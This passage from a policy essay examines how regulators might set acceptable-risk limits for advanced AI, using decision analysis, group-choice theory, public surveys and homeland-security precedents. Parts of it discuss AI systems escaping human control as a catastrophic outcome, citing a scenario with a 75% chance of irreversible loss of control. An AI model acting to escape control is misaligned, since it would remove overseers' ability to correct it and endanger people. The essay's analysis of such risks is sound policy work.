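Even Jones's lower figures are far above the panel's one in 5 million, mainly because Jones compares using AI with never using it. A 4.9% chance of extinction amounts to about 390 million expected deaths. It may be reasonable to accept that risk for permanently faster growth, but it would be absurd to accept it just to get the same growth six months sooner.

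Jones takes up the reverse question in a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone and a life is valued at $10 million, each American should be willing to pay $100,000 to eliminate the risk, which is more than a year's output per person. With the paper's central assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years on reducing the risk. The average across many simulations is more than 8%. These figures count only people alive today, but they also assume, though nobody knows whether this is true, that spending can eliminate half of the risk and that spending one year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction.

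The panel's linear scale would give an impossible answer to the same question. At $100 million per death, it would justify paying $8 quadrillion to avoid a 1% chance of losing 8 billion people, more than 60 times what the world produces in a year. A constant exchange rate between money and deaths can't hold when the sums approach everything people have. Jones avoids this problem because people in the model value each remaining dollar more as they give up more of their income.

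In newer work, Gan considers limits on risk and delay together. In a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control. Doing much more safety research first would cut this to 8%, even if the research were only just productive enough to meet both the risk cap and a one-year limit on delay. Customers would then lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

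Gan doesn't convert risk into services, but we can with the break-even formula. The policy removes 67 percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile if losing control would be at least 0.13 ÷ 0.67, or about a fifth, as bad as losing five years of AI services. Almost anyone would consider losing control far worse than that, so the policy would be worthwhile even if the 75% were a large overestimate.

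### Future generations and bounds on the loss

If a regulator also counted the people whom extinction would prevent from being born, and they numbered 100 times today's population, the loss would be 101 times as large. Avoiding six months' delay would then justify accepting a risk of about one in 540 million.

Counting future people can make the limit stricter or looser, because they could also benefit from AI. When γ is 2, giving the distant future much more weight lowers Jones's highest acceptable risk for a gamble on infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change in weight raises the limit from 30% to 91%, since every later generation would live longer.

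The second result applies only if the alternative is never to have AI. A six-month delay would deprive people alive today of six months of benefits, but would hardly affect someone born in 200 years, who would get the treatments either way. Extinction would prevent that person from being born. Giving more weight to future generations therefore makes the limit stricter when the decision is about when to release a model. In earlier work, Bostrom found that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk and future people count.

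Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people disagree, and that their view would justify lower limits. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives one reason to treat the two cases differently. People can partly make up for their own deaths by having children who outlive them, but in an extinction the children die too.

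A regulator might worry that any tiny chance of a vast loss would then override everything else. It could cap the loss it counts, for example at 100 million deaths, but this seems worse than accepting that extinction deserves a very low limit. With that cap, avoiding six months' delay would justify a risk of one in 67,000 of an event that killed 100 million people or more. The regulator would have to treat the deaths of 8 billion people as no worse than the deaths of 100 million, and would see no benefit in a precaution that reduced the first to the second.

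### Limits that regulators have derived from tradeoffs

US medical regulators have already used people's stated tradeoffs to judge an acceptable risk of death. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a research contractor surveyed 540 American adults with obesity about weight-loss devices. *Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making* describes the survey's discrete choice experiments, in which participants chose between devices that differed in effectiveness, safety and other attributes. The researchers used these choices to build a tool that calculates the maximum acceptable risk, the highest chance of death that patients would accept for a given weight loss. The tool can also calculate the weight loss patients would require to accept a given risk. A risk-tolerant patient would need to lose about 10% of body weight to accept a 0.01% chance of death.

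The FDA used the results when it considered the Maestro, an implant that blocks signals in a nerve to the stomach. According to *MAESTRO RECHARGEABLE SYSTEM*, Innolitics' copy of the FDA's summary, trial patients with a working device lost 24.4% of their excess weight in a year, compared with 15.9% for patients with a sham device. The 8.5-point difference fell short of the ten-point target, and the device also missed its other effectiveness target. It met its safety target, and nobody in the trial died.

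The FDA approved the Maestro in January 2015. According to The Pink Sheet's *FDA Weighs Patients' Risk Tolerance in Approving Obesity Device*, the agency relied partly on the survey's finding that patients would take more risk to lose weight. RTI International, the contractor's parent organisation, says this was the first time a patient preference study had affected the approval of a new device.

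At the trial's average body mass index, patients with a working device lost about 9.5% of their total weight, close to what a risk-tolerant patient would want in exchange for a 0.01% chance of death. But compared with the sham device, the gain was only about 3% of total weight. The decision therefore depends on whether the regulator credits the device with all the weight patients lost or only with the extra loss compared with the sham. An AI regulator faces the same choice when it decides how many of a new model's benefits people would have got without it.

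Few approvals followed this example. By 2020, according to *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process*, the FDA had included patients' preferences in five completed device decisions. One obstacle was the lack of standards for choosing how to measure those preferences. Devices are also an easier case than AI, because the person who takes the risk gets the benefit and can refuse the operation. People who would die in an AI-assisted epidemic have no such choice, so a survey of AI users couldn't justify a risk to everyone else.

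Shipping regulators derived a limit from aviation's ratio of revenue to deaths, choosing aviation for its good statistics and excellent safety record. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that airlines take in $2 billion in revenue for every passenger who dies. Applying this ratio to an AI company with $50 billion in yearly revenue would allow 25 expected deaths a year. If the only danger were an event that killed 10,000 people, the limit on its probability would be 0.25% a year.

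This method gives a definite answer without asking anyone to put a price on a life, but it still implies one. A company could double its permitted risk by doubling its prices. The method also assumes that aviation has struck the right balance. Air travel is so safe partly because safety measures turned out to be affordable, so its death rate is weak evidence of how many deaths its benefits would justify.

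### From an uncertain estimate to a capability threshold

A regulator can only apply a limit if someone estimates the risk, and the estimates vary widely. Suppose three assessors put the chance of the 10,000-death event at 1%, 3% and 40%. The median is 3%, below the panel's limit of 10%, but the mean is 14.7%. If the regulator trusts the assessors equally, it should use the mean, because the break-even formula depends on the expected loss. One high estimate can then push the result over the limit, so the regulator should find out why that assessor disagrees before relying on any average.

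Large errors don't always matter. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Even 5% is more than 250,000 times the one in 5 million that would justify a six-month delay. The delay would still be worthwhile if it removed only a thousandth of that risk, even if the researchers had also overestimated the risk a hundredfold.

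For smaller disasters, where the estimate and the limit may be close, a regulator can use the limit to set a capability threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing thresholds for misuse on expected harm. For each kind of misuse, analysts would describe representative scenarios and separate the harm AI adds from the harm that would happen anyway. They would then link the numbers in the risk model to measurable indicators, such as an AI system's benchmark score.

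Suppose there is a 40% chance that a capable group will attempt a biological attack within five years, and a 2% chance that the attempt would succeed without AI. An AI model that raises the chance of success to 27% would add 0.40 × 0.25, or 10 percentage points, to the risk of a successful attack, which is exactly the panel's limit. If tests suggest that models scoring 75 on a laboratory benchmark give this much help, 75 becomes the capability threshold.

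Suppose the chance of an attempt is only 10%. Even a model that guaranteed success would then add just 9.8 percentage points, so no score would be high enough to trigger the threshold. A fourfold error in the chance of an attempt, which has nothing to do with the model, could therefore remove the threshold. With the catastrophe-averse limit of 1.4%, there would still be a threshold, but models would reach it once they raised the chance of success to about 16%.

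The calculation also depends on the baseline, and according to Ziosi and colleagues, developers choose it in different ways. If each company compares its model with a world in which its rivals have already released similar ones, every company can say that its model adds almost no risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies might then all behave recklessly because they expect the others to. A regulator should therefore set one baseline for all companies.

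The regulator can also match its response to the quality of the estimate. An estimate too weak to justify a ban is still enough to justify asking for better evidence. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company that exceeds a risk threshold might have to notify its board or the regulator, or pay for more thorough tests by outsiders.

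## Whose weights should count

Every limit so far is based on one panel's values. Suppose the regulator appoints a second panel to weigh the same swings, and its members score liberties at 100, delay at 80, deaths at 60 and economic loss at 10. Both panels consider a precaution that adds one level of monitoring and cuts the probability of the 10,000-death event by 10 percentage points.

| | First panel | Second panel | Average |
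|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on deaths | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Weight on delay | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Weight on economic loss | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Weight on liberties | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Gain from the lower risk | 0.06 | 0.028 | 0.044 |
| Cost of the extra monitoring | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Smallest cut that would justify it | 6.7 points | 35.7 points | 15.9 points |
| Decision | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |

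### What averaging hides

One panel wants the monitoring, and the other thinks its drawbacks outweigh its benefits by more than three to one. A regulator who saw only the averages would think the group was mildly opposed. Nobody on either panel holds the averaged view that a cut of about 16 points would be just enough.

A regulator who knew about the split could look for a precaution that both panels would accept. If a six-week delay cut the risk by the same 10 points, the first panel would lose 0.015 from the delay and the second 0.02, but each would gain more than that from the lower risk.

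Averaging also gives panels a reason to exaggerate. If the first panel expected to be outweighed, it could pretend to care only about deaths. The averaged gain would then rise to 0.064 and the averaged cost would fall to 0.05, so the regulator would impose the monitoring. The second panel could respond by pretending to care only about liberties, and the regulator would then learn nothing about either panel's real tradeoffs.

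If the regulator needs only one number, it can use the median instead. Each member states the smallest cut in risk that would justify the extra monitoring, and the regulator takes the middle answer. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median beats any other number in a majority vote if each voter likes a number less the further it is from their favourite. A member who already wants a number above the median can't raise the median by asking for an even higher one. But the median doesn't reflect how strongly members feel. It also gives little guidance when two equal groups disagree, since any number between 6.7 and 35.7 points would then split the vote evenly.

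### What the theory of group choice allows

Majority voting works less well for choosing between whole policies, because most voters can prefer some alternative to whichever policy the regulator picks. Suppose the options are the strict limit, the loose limit and general monitoring with no delay. A third of voters care most about deaths, and rank general monitoring first and the loose limit last. Another third fear deaths but hate surveillance, so they rank the strict limit first and general monitoring last. The rest mind delay most, and rank the loose limit first and the strict limit last. Two-thirds of voters then prefer general monitoring to the strict limit, two-thirds prefer the strict limit to the loose one, and two-thirds prefer the loose limit to general monitoring.

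In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet five conditions at once. The method must work for any set of individual rankings, and no single member's preferences can always prevail. It must be possible for the group to prefer any option to any other. An option must not fall in the group's ranking because a member moved it up, and removing one option must not change the order of the rest.

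Arrow's theorem assumes that the method uses only rankings. The first panel's ranking shows that it prefers general monitoring to the strict limit, but not that the gap is only 0.04. Keeney (1975), in *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility*, replaced the rankings with scores that show strength of preference and kept conditions very like Arrow's. Many formulas then satisfy them when everyone knows what each option will lead to. When the results are uncertain, only one kind does:

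U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ

Each u is one member's expected utility, and each k is the weight given to that member. No weight can be negative, and at least two must be above zero.

The proof uses a result that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that society and all its members judge uncertain options by expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. These assumptions imply that society's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

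These results don't determine the weights. Each person's scale runs from 0 to 1 only by convention, so the scores can't show whether moving from 0 to 1 matters as much to one person as to another. Someone has to judge that. Keeney suggests asking whether it would be better to move Ann from her worst outcome to her best or to do the same for Bob. If helping Ann is better, the next question is how far up her scale she would have to move for the two improvements to be equally good. If the answer is 0.6, Bob's weight is 60% of Ann's. Either an outsider, whom Keeney calls a "benevolent dictator", or the group itself can answer these questions, but a group that can't agree on the weights can't use the method.

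The averages in the table gave both panels equal weight on their 0-to-1 scales. The regulator could just as reasonably treat one death, or one level of monitoring, as equally bad for both panels. The smallest cut in risk that would justify the extra monitoring depends on this choice:

| What the regulator treats as equal for both panels | Smallest cut that would justify one more level of monitoring |
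|---|---|
| One level of monitoring | 11 points |
| Moving all four attributes from worst to best | 16 points |
| One death | 19 points |
| A loss of $1 billion | 27 points |

Each row averages the same two sets of opinions in a way that looks fair. At 10 points, a regulator would refuse the monitoring under all four averages, but at 20 points it would accept the monitoring under three and refuse it under one. A regulator that reports an average should therefore say which unit it held equal and show whether holding a different unit equal would have changed the decision.

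The group can also cap each member's influence. *A Note on a Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility* proposes doing this with stricter versions of Keeney's rule against dictators. Such a cap would stop one member from dominating, but it wouldn't stop a faction from exaggerating together.

A weighted sum also ignores how risks are shared. Suppose one policy is certain to cause a disaster in exactly one of two countries, with equal chances for each. Another has a 50% chance of a disaster in both and a 50% chance of none. Each country faces a 50% risk under either policy, so a weighted sum rates them equally. Keeney points out, with a similar example, that people may prefer the second because it is fair to both sides. Someone averse to catastrophes would prefer the first, because it rules out a disaster in both countries. *Group Decision Making Using Cardinal Social Welfare Functions*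 (Keeney and Kirkwood, 1975) covers which other formulas a group could use and what each one assumes.

### When people also disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's result assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose the first panel thinks the extra monitoring would cut the risk by only 5 percentage points, and the second thinks it would cut it by 30. Both panels would reject the monitoring, because the first expects a gain of 0.03 for a cost of 0.04 and the second expects a gain of 0.084 for a cost of 0.10. But a regulator who averaged the panels' weights and their probabilities would expect a cut of 17.5 points and a gain of 0.077 for a cost of 0.07, and so would impose the monitoring that both panels rejected.

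Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation*, proved that this problem is general. They assumed that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. They also assumed that the group adopts any belief all its members share and never chooses an option when everyone prefers another. A group can meet all these conditions only by adopting one member's beliefs and ignoring everyone else's.

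Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, reply that a group needn't follow a unanimous preference that depends on contradictory beliefs. In their example, two gentlemen agree to a duel in which the loser will die. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0, and losing at −5. Both want to fight only because each is at least 85% sure he will win. They can't both be right, so their agreement is a poor reason to think the duel is a good idea. Gilboa and colleagues therefore require society to follow a unanimous preference only when its members agree on the probabilities. With this weaker condition, society can average beliefs and values separately.

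This reply seems right for the two panels. If both accepted that the monitoring would cut the risk by 17.5 points, the first would want it and the second would still refuse, so they agreed only because their beliefs differed. The regulator should get one estimate from its assessors, show it to both panels, and ask them only about their values and whether they believe the estimate, since a panel that doesn't trust the assessors may express its doubts through its weights.

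The assessors' own estimates can be averaged in more than one way. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that a group that updates its beliefs rationally as evidence arrives has to use ordinary averages for values but geometric averages for beliefs. For a single event, this means multiplying the n assessors' odds together and taking the nth root. If the group uses ordinary averages for beliefs, it can get different answers depending on whether its members update before or after averaging.

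The choice of average could decide whether a risk falls within the limit. The three assessors who put the chance of the 10,000-death event at 1%, 3% and 40% have an ordinary average of 14.7%, which is above the first panel's limit of 10%. The geometric average of their odds gives a probability of 5.6%, which is below it. A regulator should fix the averaging rule before it sees the estimates, so that no one can pick the rule that gives the answer they want.

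### Candidates for setting the weights

**Company leaders** now set the weights whenever they decide to release a model. They know most about what their models can do and can decide quickly, but they also profit from releasing them. Some leaders of frontier AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, which suggests that they don't want the job. In a survey of 933 Australians, only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe (Noetel, 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*).

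**Regulators** have no stake in a company's profits and can apply the same weights to every company, but they may depend on those companies for information. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 American national security specialists, 87% of whom had worked for the government. Many said that officials lacked the expertise to check companies' claims, and one warned that this let companies shape policy to "prioritize profit over the public interest". This is a bigger problem for estimating risks than for setting weights, since a regulator doesn't need to understand a model to decide how bad monitoring is. But a regulator that accepts a company's forecast of medical breakthroughs will put too much weight on delay.

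**Legislatures** have the best claim to decide, because voters can remove their members. But they have reasons not to state a tradeoff openly, because an opponent could quote it after a disaster. A bare majority could also ignore everyone else. If parties that shared the two panels' values took turns in power, the cut in risk needed to justify more monitoring would change more than fivefold after each election, and companies could not plan for that. Gilboa and colleagues similarly worry that a ruling party may feel free to ignore minorities if it thinks nobody can combine people's preferences anyway. A legislature could reduce these swings by fixing a range of weights that both main parties can accept.

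**Expert panels** can give detailed and consistent answers, but their members' expertise is mostly in predicting what will happen. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked specialists how much risk of a catastrophe, defined as more than 10 million deaths, society should accept for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. The largest group (35%) would accept a risk below 1%, while 26% would accept a risk of 5% or more, including 12% who would accept at least 20%. Another 24% were too uncertain to name a figure. A 1% risk means at least 100,000 expected deaths and a 20% risk at least 2 million, so specialists with similar careers disagreed by a factor of 20 or more.

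The respondents were also a selected group. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, paid for the survey, and the Institute for Security and Technology recruited people through its professional networks. Its paper, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), reports that 61% thought the risk was at or above their own limit, but only 56 people gave figures for both. Of these, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit and 16% put it in the same range, some of whom may have thought the risk was acceptable.

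Experts may also use a scale that someone else has weighted. Journal of Cyber Policy's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* describes an Australian panel for which a "catastrophic" harm meant more than 1,000 Australian deaths a year or more than $20 billion in economic harm. That is $20 million per death, about 200 times the ratio in the definition that MIT Sloan reports for its 272 experts. These ratios affect which harms the experts call catastrophic, though they aren't prices. The panel followed the method of Britain's national risk assessment. The panel put the chance of losing control of an AI system within five years at 10% to 20%, according to The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*. Experts are better placed to make that kind of estimate than to choose the scale.

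**Citizens' assemblies** bring together randomly chosen members of the public, who hear evidence over several weekends and then make recommendations. Members have time to study the options, and few own shares in AI companies. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters repealed the ban in a referendum the next year. Ordinary people can also weigh risks. Groups have ranked homeland security risks after discussing them, and local stakeholders have weighted objectives for running dams.

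However, an assembly is small enough for chance to decide the majority. If the public were evenly split between the two panels' values, a random sample of 100 people would often split 45 to 55. The organisers also choose the speakers and the ranges, which can change the weights substantially. A government could run two assemblies with different organisers and publish both sets of weights. The legislature could then choose one set or use the range between them, and the regulator would apply the result to each model. This would be slow, but the weights wouldn't need to change with every new model.

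### What the public would accept

Surveys reach more people than an assembly can, but most polls about AI don't require respondents to make tradeoffs. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), eight in ten Americans said the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control, and the same proportion wanted it to protect workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly, while about half rated promoting innovation as highly important. A CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026), found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. These answers show which direction people want policy to go in but not how far, because respondents can call every goal important without choosing between them.

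Survey results also depend on the options offered. Minderoo (2026) reports that most Australians prefer a "balanced" approach to regulation when it is available, but 69% choose strict rules when the only alternative is minimal ones. Opinion can also shift quickly. The Lowy Institute found that 64% of Australians think AI's risks outweigh its benefits, up 12 points since 2024.

The Australian survey that Noetel describes, the University of Queensland's *Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, comes closer to what a regulator needs. Its technical report dates from November 2025, according to the university's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). Four in five respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and most would support even a 50-year delay.

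A ten-year delay that removes 4.5 percentage points of risk removes 0.45 points a year. Noetel's article doesn't define "catastrophic", so this rate can't be converted into a single number of deaths. The table shows the conversion for three possible death tolls, assuming the 50-year delay removes the same amount of risk.

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Expected deaths avoided per month of a ten-year delay | Expected deaths avoided per month of a 50-year delay |
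|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 375 | 75 |
| 10 million | 3,750 | 750 |
| 8 billion | 3 million | 600,000 |

The first panel treats a month of delay as equivalent to 250 deaths, and the second to about 560. If a catastrophe means 10 million deaths or more, both panels would support both the ten-year and the 50-year delay, so the regulator can't tell from the public's answers which panel the public agrees with. If it means 1 million deaths, the first panel would support the ten-year delay and the second would not, and neither would support the 50-year one. These comparisons apply the panels' rates to delays far longer than the 24 months they considered. The regulator also can't tell whether respondents really think a 50-year delay is worthwhile or whether, as with the birds in the oil ponds, the size of the number hardly affected their answers.

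Half of the respondents would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a person with 40 years left would, on average, lose 0.4 years of life and gain almost 20 by accepting. Refusing could still be reasonable. Respondents might care about future generations, think that nobody has the right to gamble with everyone's life, or doubt that AI would deliver the benefits. A regulator should treat these reasons differently, because counting future generations affects the size of the loss, a right might call for a fixed limit on risk, and doubts about the benefits should be assessed using evidence.

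Another answer seems to point to a much lower limit. Noetel reports that 94% of respondents expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying, which has a 1-in-30-million risk of death per flight and kills about 150 people a year. A regulator could apply that standard in at least two very different ways, and the respondents probably had neither in mind. If it allowed AI the same total of 150 expected deaths a year, an event that killed 10,000 people could have a probability of up to 1.5% a year. If it allowed a 1-in-30-million risk of death each time someone used AI, and a billion people used it once a day, the total would be about 12,000 expected deaths a year.

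These answers are useful evidence against a risk limit that gives early access a very high value, but they can't determine what the limit should be. A government that allowed a 5% risk of catastrophe to avoid a ten-year delay would be acting against the stated wishes of most Australians surveyed. Choosing a specific limit would require a survey that specified the death toll and what people would lose by waiting, and gave different groups different figures to see whether their answers changed. The survey should also ask for reasons, as *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) did for a milder risk. Its respondents read a scenario about using generative AI to resolve legal conflicts, rated how severe and widespread the risks were, and explained the tradeoffs behind their willingness to accept them.

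### People who have no vote

Most of the people a frontier AI model could kill live outside the country that regulates it. A country with 4% of the world's population that counted only its own citizens' deaths would count 400 of the 10,000 deaths, if they were spread evenly around the world. With the first panel's weights, and with the economic loss and the delay still counted in full, the break-even probability for avoiding a six-month delay would rise from 10% to 28%. An extra level of monitoring would need to cut the risk by 18.5 percentage points instead of 6.7. Each country would therefore accept too much risk and take too few precautions, even if all countries had identical values.

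The survey of national security specialists asked how much risk "society" should accept for AI leadership, but all the respondents were based in the United States. The strategic benefits of leading would go mainly to one country, while the 10 million dead could be anywhere. A legislature can partly correct for this by requiring the regulator to count all deaths equally, as the running example does. It can also invite foreign members onto the panel. But a country that applied a strict limit alone would bear the whole burden of it, while most of the lives saved would be elsewhere, so governments have a reason to agree on common limits.

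Future people can't join a panel or answer a survey. Harsanyi's and Keeney's formulas don't help much, because they combine the utilities of a fixed group, and a decision about extinction affects who will exist. A government can appoint someone to represent future people, as Wales has done with its Future Generations Commissioner. The Commissioner can make recommendations to public bodies but can't overrule them. The legislature would still have to decide how much weight to give the representative's advice.

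## The record in homeland security

Homeland security is the closest precedent for setting an AI risk limit. Since September 11, 2001, American officials have had to decide how much spending, delay and surveillance to accept in order to prevent rare attacks that could kill thousands. They have little history for estimating the chance of an attack, and their opponents adapt to whatever they do. Decision analysts, including Ralph Keeney, offered them multi-attribute methods for making these choices.

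### Lost liberties as a cost

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews US regulations for the White House. In February 2003 it asked the public how agencies could better estimate how much "time, convenience, privacy, and economic productivity" people lose to security rules. *New Scale for Toting Up Lost Freedom vs. Security* (Andrews, 2003), a New York Times report on the request, quoted John Graham, who ran regulatory affairs at OMB, as saying, "People are willing to accept some burdens, some intrusion on their privacy".

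The White House's final report, published later in 2003, counted 22 comments on terrorism and homeland security. Most supported cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis, and two opposed it. OMB replied that an agency must first check that a rule respects people's legal rights, but that a lawful rule can still reduce people's privacy or liberty, and the agency should count that loss. This follows the same order as setting fixed limits first and then weighing only the policies that meet them.

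Agencies already valued lost time in other rules as a percentage of wages, but they had no such precedent for privacy. Many also had no estimate of the security rules' benefits. The report lists 69 of these rules, and only one of the last 14 had an estimate of its benefits. An agency with a dollar value for privacy still couldn't have told whether the other 13 were worthwhile. It could only have calculated how many attacks each rule would have to prevent to justify its costs.

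### Lawyer confidentiality and lives

*Countering Terrorism*, an essay by Keeney in the record of OMB's consultation, does assign a numerical value to one liberty. It discusses a Justice Department decision to let the authorities monitor conversations between some people in federal custody and their lawyers. Keeney supposes that monitoring 1,200 people would bring a 10% chance of averting an attack that would kill 50, and that 500 people losing confidentiality is as bad as one death from terrorism.

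The monitoring then saves five lives on average (10% of 50). The 1,200 losses of confidentiality are as bad as 2.4 deaths (1,200 ÷ 500), so the policy comes out ahead by the equivalent of 2.6 deaths. It would stop being worthwhile if any one of three numbers changed enough:

| Quantity | Keeney's figure | Break-even figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of averting the attack | 10% | 4.8% |
| People monitored | 1,200 | 2,500 |
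| Losses of confidentiality as bad as one death | 500 | 240 |

Keeney offers the 500 as an illustration and recommends that people with different perspectives discuss what the figure should be. One way to test it is to suppose that one in 100 monitored detainees is innocent and goes to prison for years because they were afraid to speak freely to their lawyer. At Keeney's rate, five such imprisonments would be no worse than one death. Someone who disagrees would choose a number lower than 500, and below 240 the policy fails.

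The first panel in the running example treated monitoring a billion people's AI use for five years as equivalent to 4,000 deaths, or one death for every 250,000 people. Keeney's rate gives each affected person 500 times as much weight. The two rates could be consistent, since a detainee's freedom may depend on one conversation with a lawyer, but the difference shows why a single rate can't cover all civil liberties.

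Keeney deals with the precedent separately, supposing that weakening lawyer confidentiality in general is as bad as making five million people uneasy about moving around. The monitoring would also make 20 million people feel freer to go where they please, which outweighs the precedent.

This works only because both comparisons favour monitoring. If just four million people felt freer, the second comparison would count against the policy, and Keeney gives no rate for converting people's unease into lives. It is also doubtful whether the 20 million should count as a benefit. If a policy that saves five lives on average reassures that many people, much of their fear was probably exaggerated, and the government might have reassured them by publishing the odds instead.

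Analysts would do better to estimate what the precedent will lead to. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a later government extends the monitoring to 100,000 more prisoners without preventing any further attacks. That adds 10,000 expected losses of confidentiality, equivalent to 20 deaths, and the policy now does far more harm than good. The analyst should also count any lives the extension might save. An AI regulator that makes companies keep records of what people do with their models needs a similar estimate, because a later government could use the records for another purpose.

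### What people say they would accept

Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser tried to measure such tradeoffs in spring 2002 by surveying about 95 people, mostly first-year students at Harvard Law School (*Sacrificing Civil Liberties to Reduce Terrorism Risks*, 2003). They asked whether airlines should select passengers for extra searches using a profile that included race and national origin, or search everyone, which would make all passengers wait longer. Half the respondents imagined that the profile would single out other people, and the other half imagined that it would single them out.

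| Extra wait if airlines search everyone | Support for profiling others | Support for being profiled |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 45% | 50% |
| 30 minutes | 55% | 52% |
| 60 minutes | 74% | 56% |

Many people were therefore willing to give up other people's equal treatment if it shortened waiting times enough. About a quarter refused profiling even to save everyone an hour. Support for profiling was about 27 percentage points lower among nonwhite respondents, after accounting for waiting time and who would be searched, but there were only 22 of them. On a separate question, 36% of the whole sample supported making it easier for the authorities to secretly read mail and email or tap phones to prevent terrorism.

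Viscusi and Zeckhauser were surprised that people who expected more deaths from terrorism were no more willing to accept profiling. But the alternative in the question was to search everyone, which would presumably catch at least as many attackers, so people who feared terrorism had no reason to prefer profiling. The survey therefore measures how people trade equality against time, and doesn't show how much liberty they would give up to save lives.

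The same respondents had trouble judging the size of the risk. Those asked about attacks on aeroplanes gave a median estimate of about 76 deaths in the next year, and those asked about all foreign terrorist attacks gave 100, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median worst case was higher for aeroplanes alone (4,000 deaths) than for all attacks (2,000). People would pay a median of $20 extra per ticket to halve the risk of an attack on a plane and $50 to eliminate it, more than twice as much for twice the reduction. A regulator that used such answers would overpay to eliminate the remaining risk.

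*Security, At What Cost?* (2010), by the European branch of the policy research institute RAND, reports a larger exercise, a discrete choice experiment in which members of a British internet panel chose between packages of security measures, privacy and price. The packages concerned applying for a passport, travelling by rail and attending a major public event, such as the opening of the Olympics.

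| Measure | Estimated value to respondents |
|---|---|
| Passport with photograph and fingerprints | Would pay £7 |
| Passport with photograph and DNA | Would need a £19 discount |
| Sharing passport data with other government departments | Would need a £16 discount |
| Sharing it with other European countries | Would need a £23 discount |
| Sharing it with private companies | Would need a £30 discount |
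| Event: ticket check only | Would pay £0.72 |
| Event: ticket and photo identity check | Would pay £1.20 |
| Event: fingerprint or iris scan | Would pay £1.02 |

OMB was looking for figures like these. If five million people a year applied for passports, for example, sharing their data across government would impose a cost of £80 million a year, which an analyst could compare with the fraud or crime that sharing the data prevented.

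Yet people who would pay £7 to give their fingerprints must think that fingerprints make passports more secure, or useful in some other way, since nobody pays to lose privacy. Each figure therefore combines a loss of privacy with whatever security the respondent expects in return. If a regulator used such a figure to weight civil liberties and also counted the attacks prevented under deaths, it would count the security twice. A cleaner experiment would tell respondents exactly how much each measure reduces the risk.

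Preferences also depended on context. Rail passengers preferred walking through an X-ray arch or scanner to a physical search of their body and bags, although the researchers point out that the machine's images could be stored and passed on. They were comfortable with cameras that detect faces, perhaps because they were already used to cameras in stations. An estimate from a railway station may therefore be a poor guide to how people would view monitoring of what they write to an AI system at home.

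### A value model for security decisions

A survey can estimate the value of one measure at a time, but a security department has to compare hundreds. Keeney (2007), in *Modeling Values for Anti‐Terrorism Analysis*, outlined how the US Department of Homeland Security could build a single value model to do this. Keeney also proposed modelling terrorists' values, with an example about stolen plutonium, because a group that wants publicity will choose different targets from one that wants the most deaths.

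*A Value Model for Evaluating Homeland Security Decisions* (Keeney and von Winterfeldt, 2011) presents a model for those defending against terrorism. It consists of a list of objectives, a measure for each, value tradeoffs between them, and a utility function that combines them into one score. Defenders can use the model to assess terrorism risks and the benefits of countermeasures, and to rate possible attacks on a severity index.

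A severity index converts every consequence of an attack into one unit. Suppose one attack kills 500 people and costs $5 billion, and another kills 50 and costs $20 billion. If a death is equivalent to $100 million, the first attack is as bad as 550 deaths and the second as 250. At the US Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million per death, the totals are about 850 and 1,460, so the second attack is worse. A department that protected against the more severe attack would therefore protect a different target depending on the dollar value it assigned to a death.

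The benefit of a countermeasure is the amount by which it lowers expected severity. If a barrier cut the chance of the first attack by two percentage points, its benefit would be equivalent to preventing 11 deaths at the higher rate and about 17 at the lower one. The benefit is larger at the lower rate because that rate converts the same economic loss into more deaths.

Keeney and von Winterfeldt based their model on earlier literature, a survey and their own experience building value models. That is a sensible way to produce a first draft, but the tradeoffs would have official standing only if the department or Congress adopted them.

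### When supporters and opponents disagree about everything

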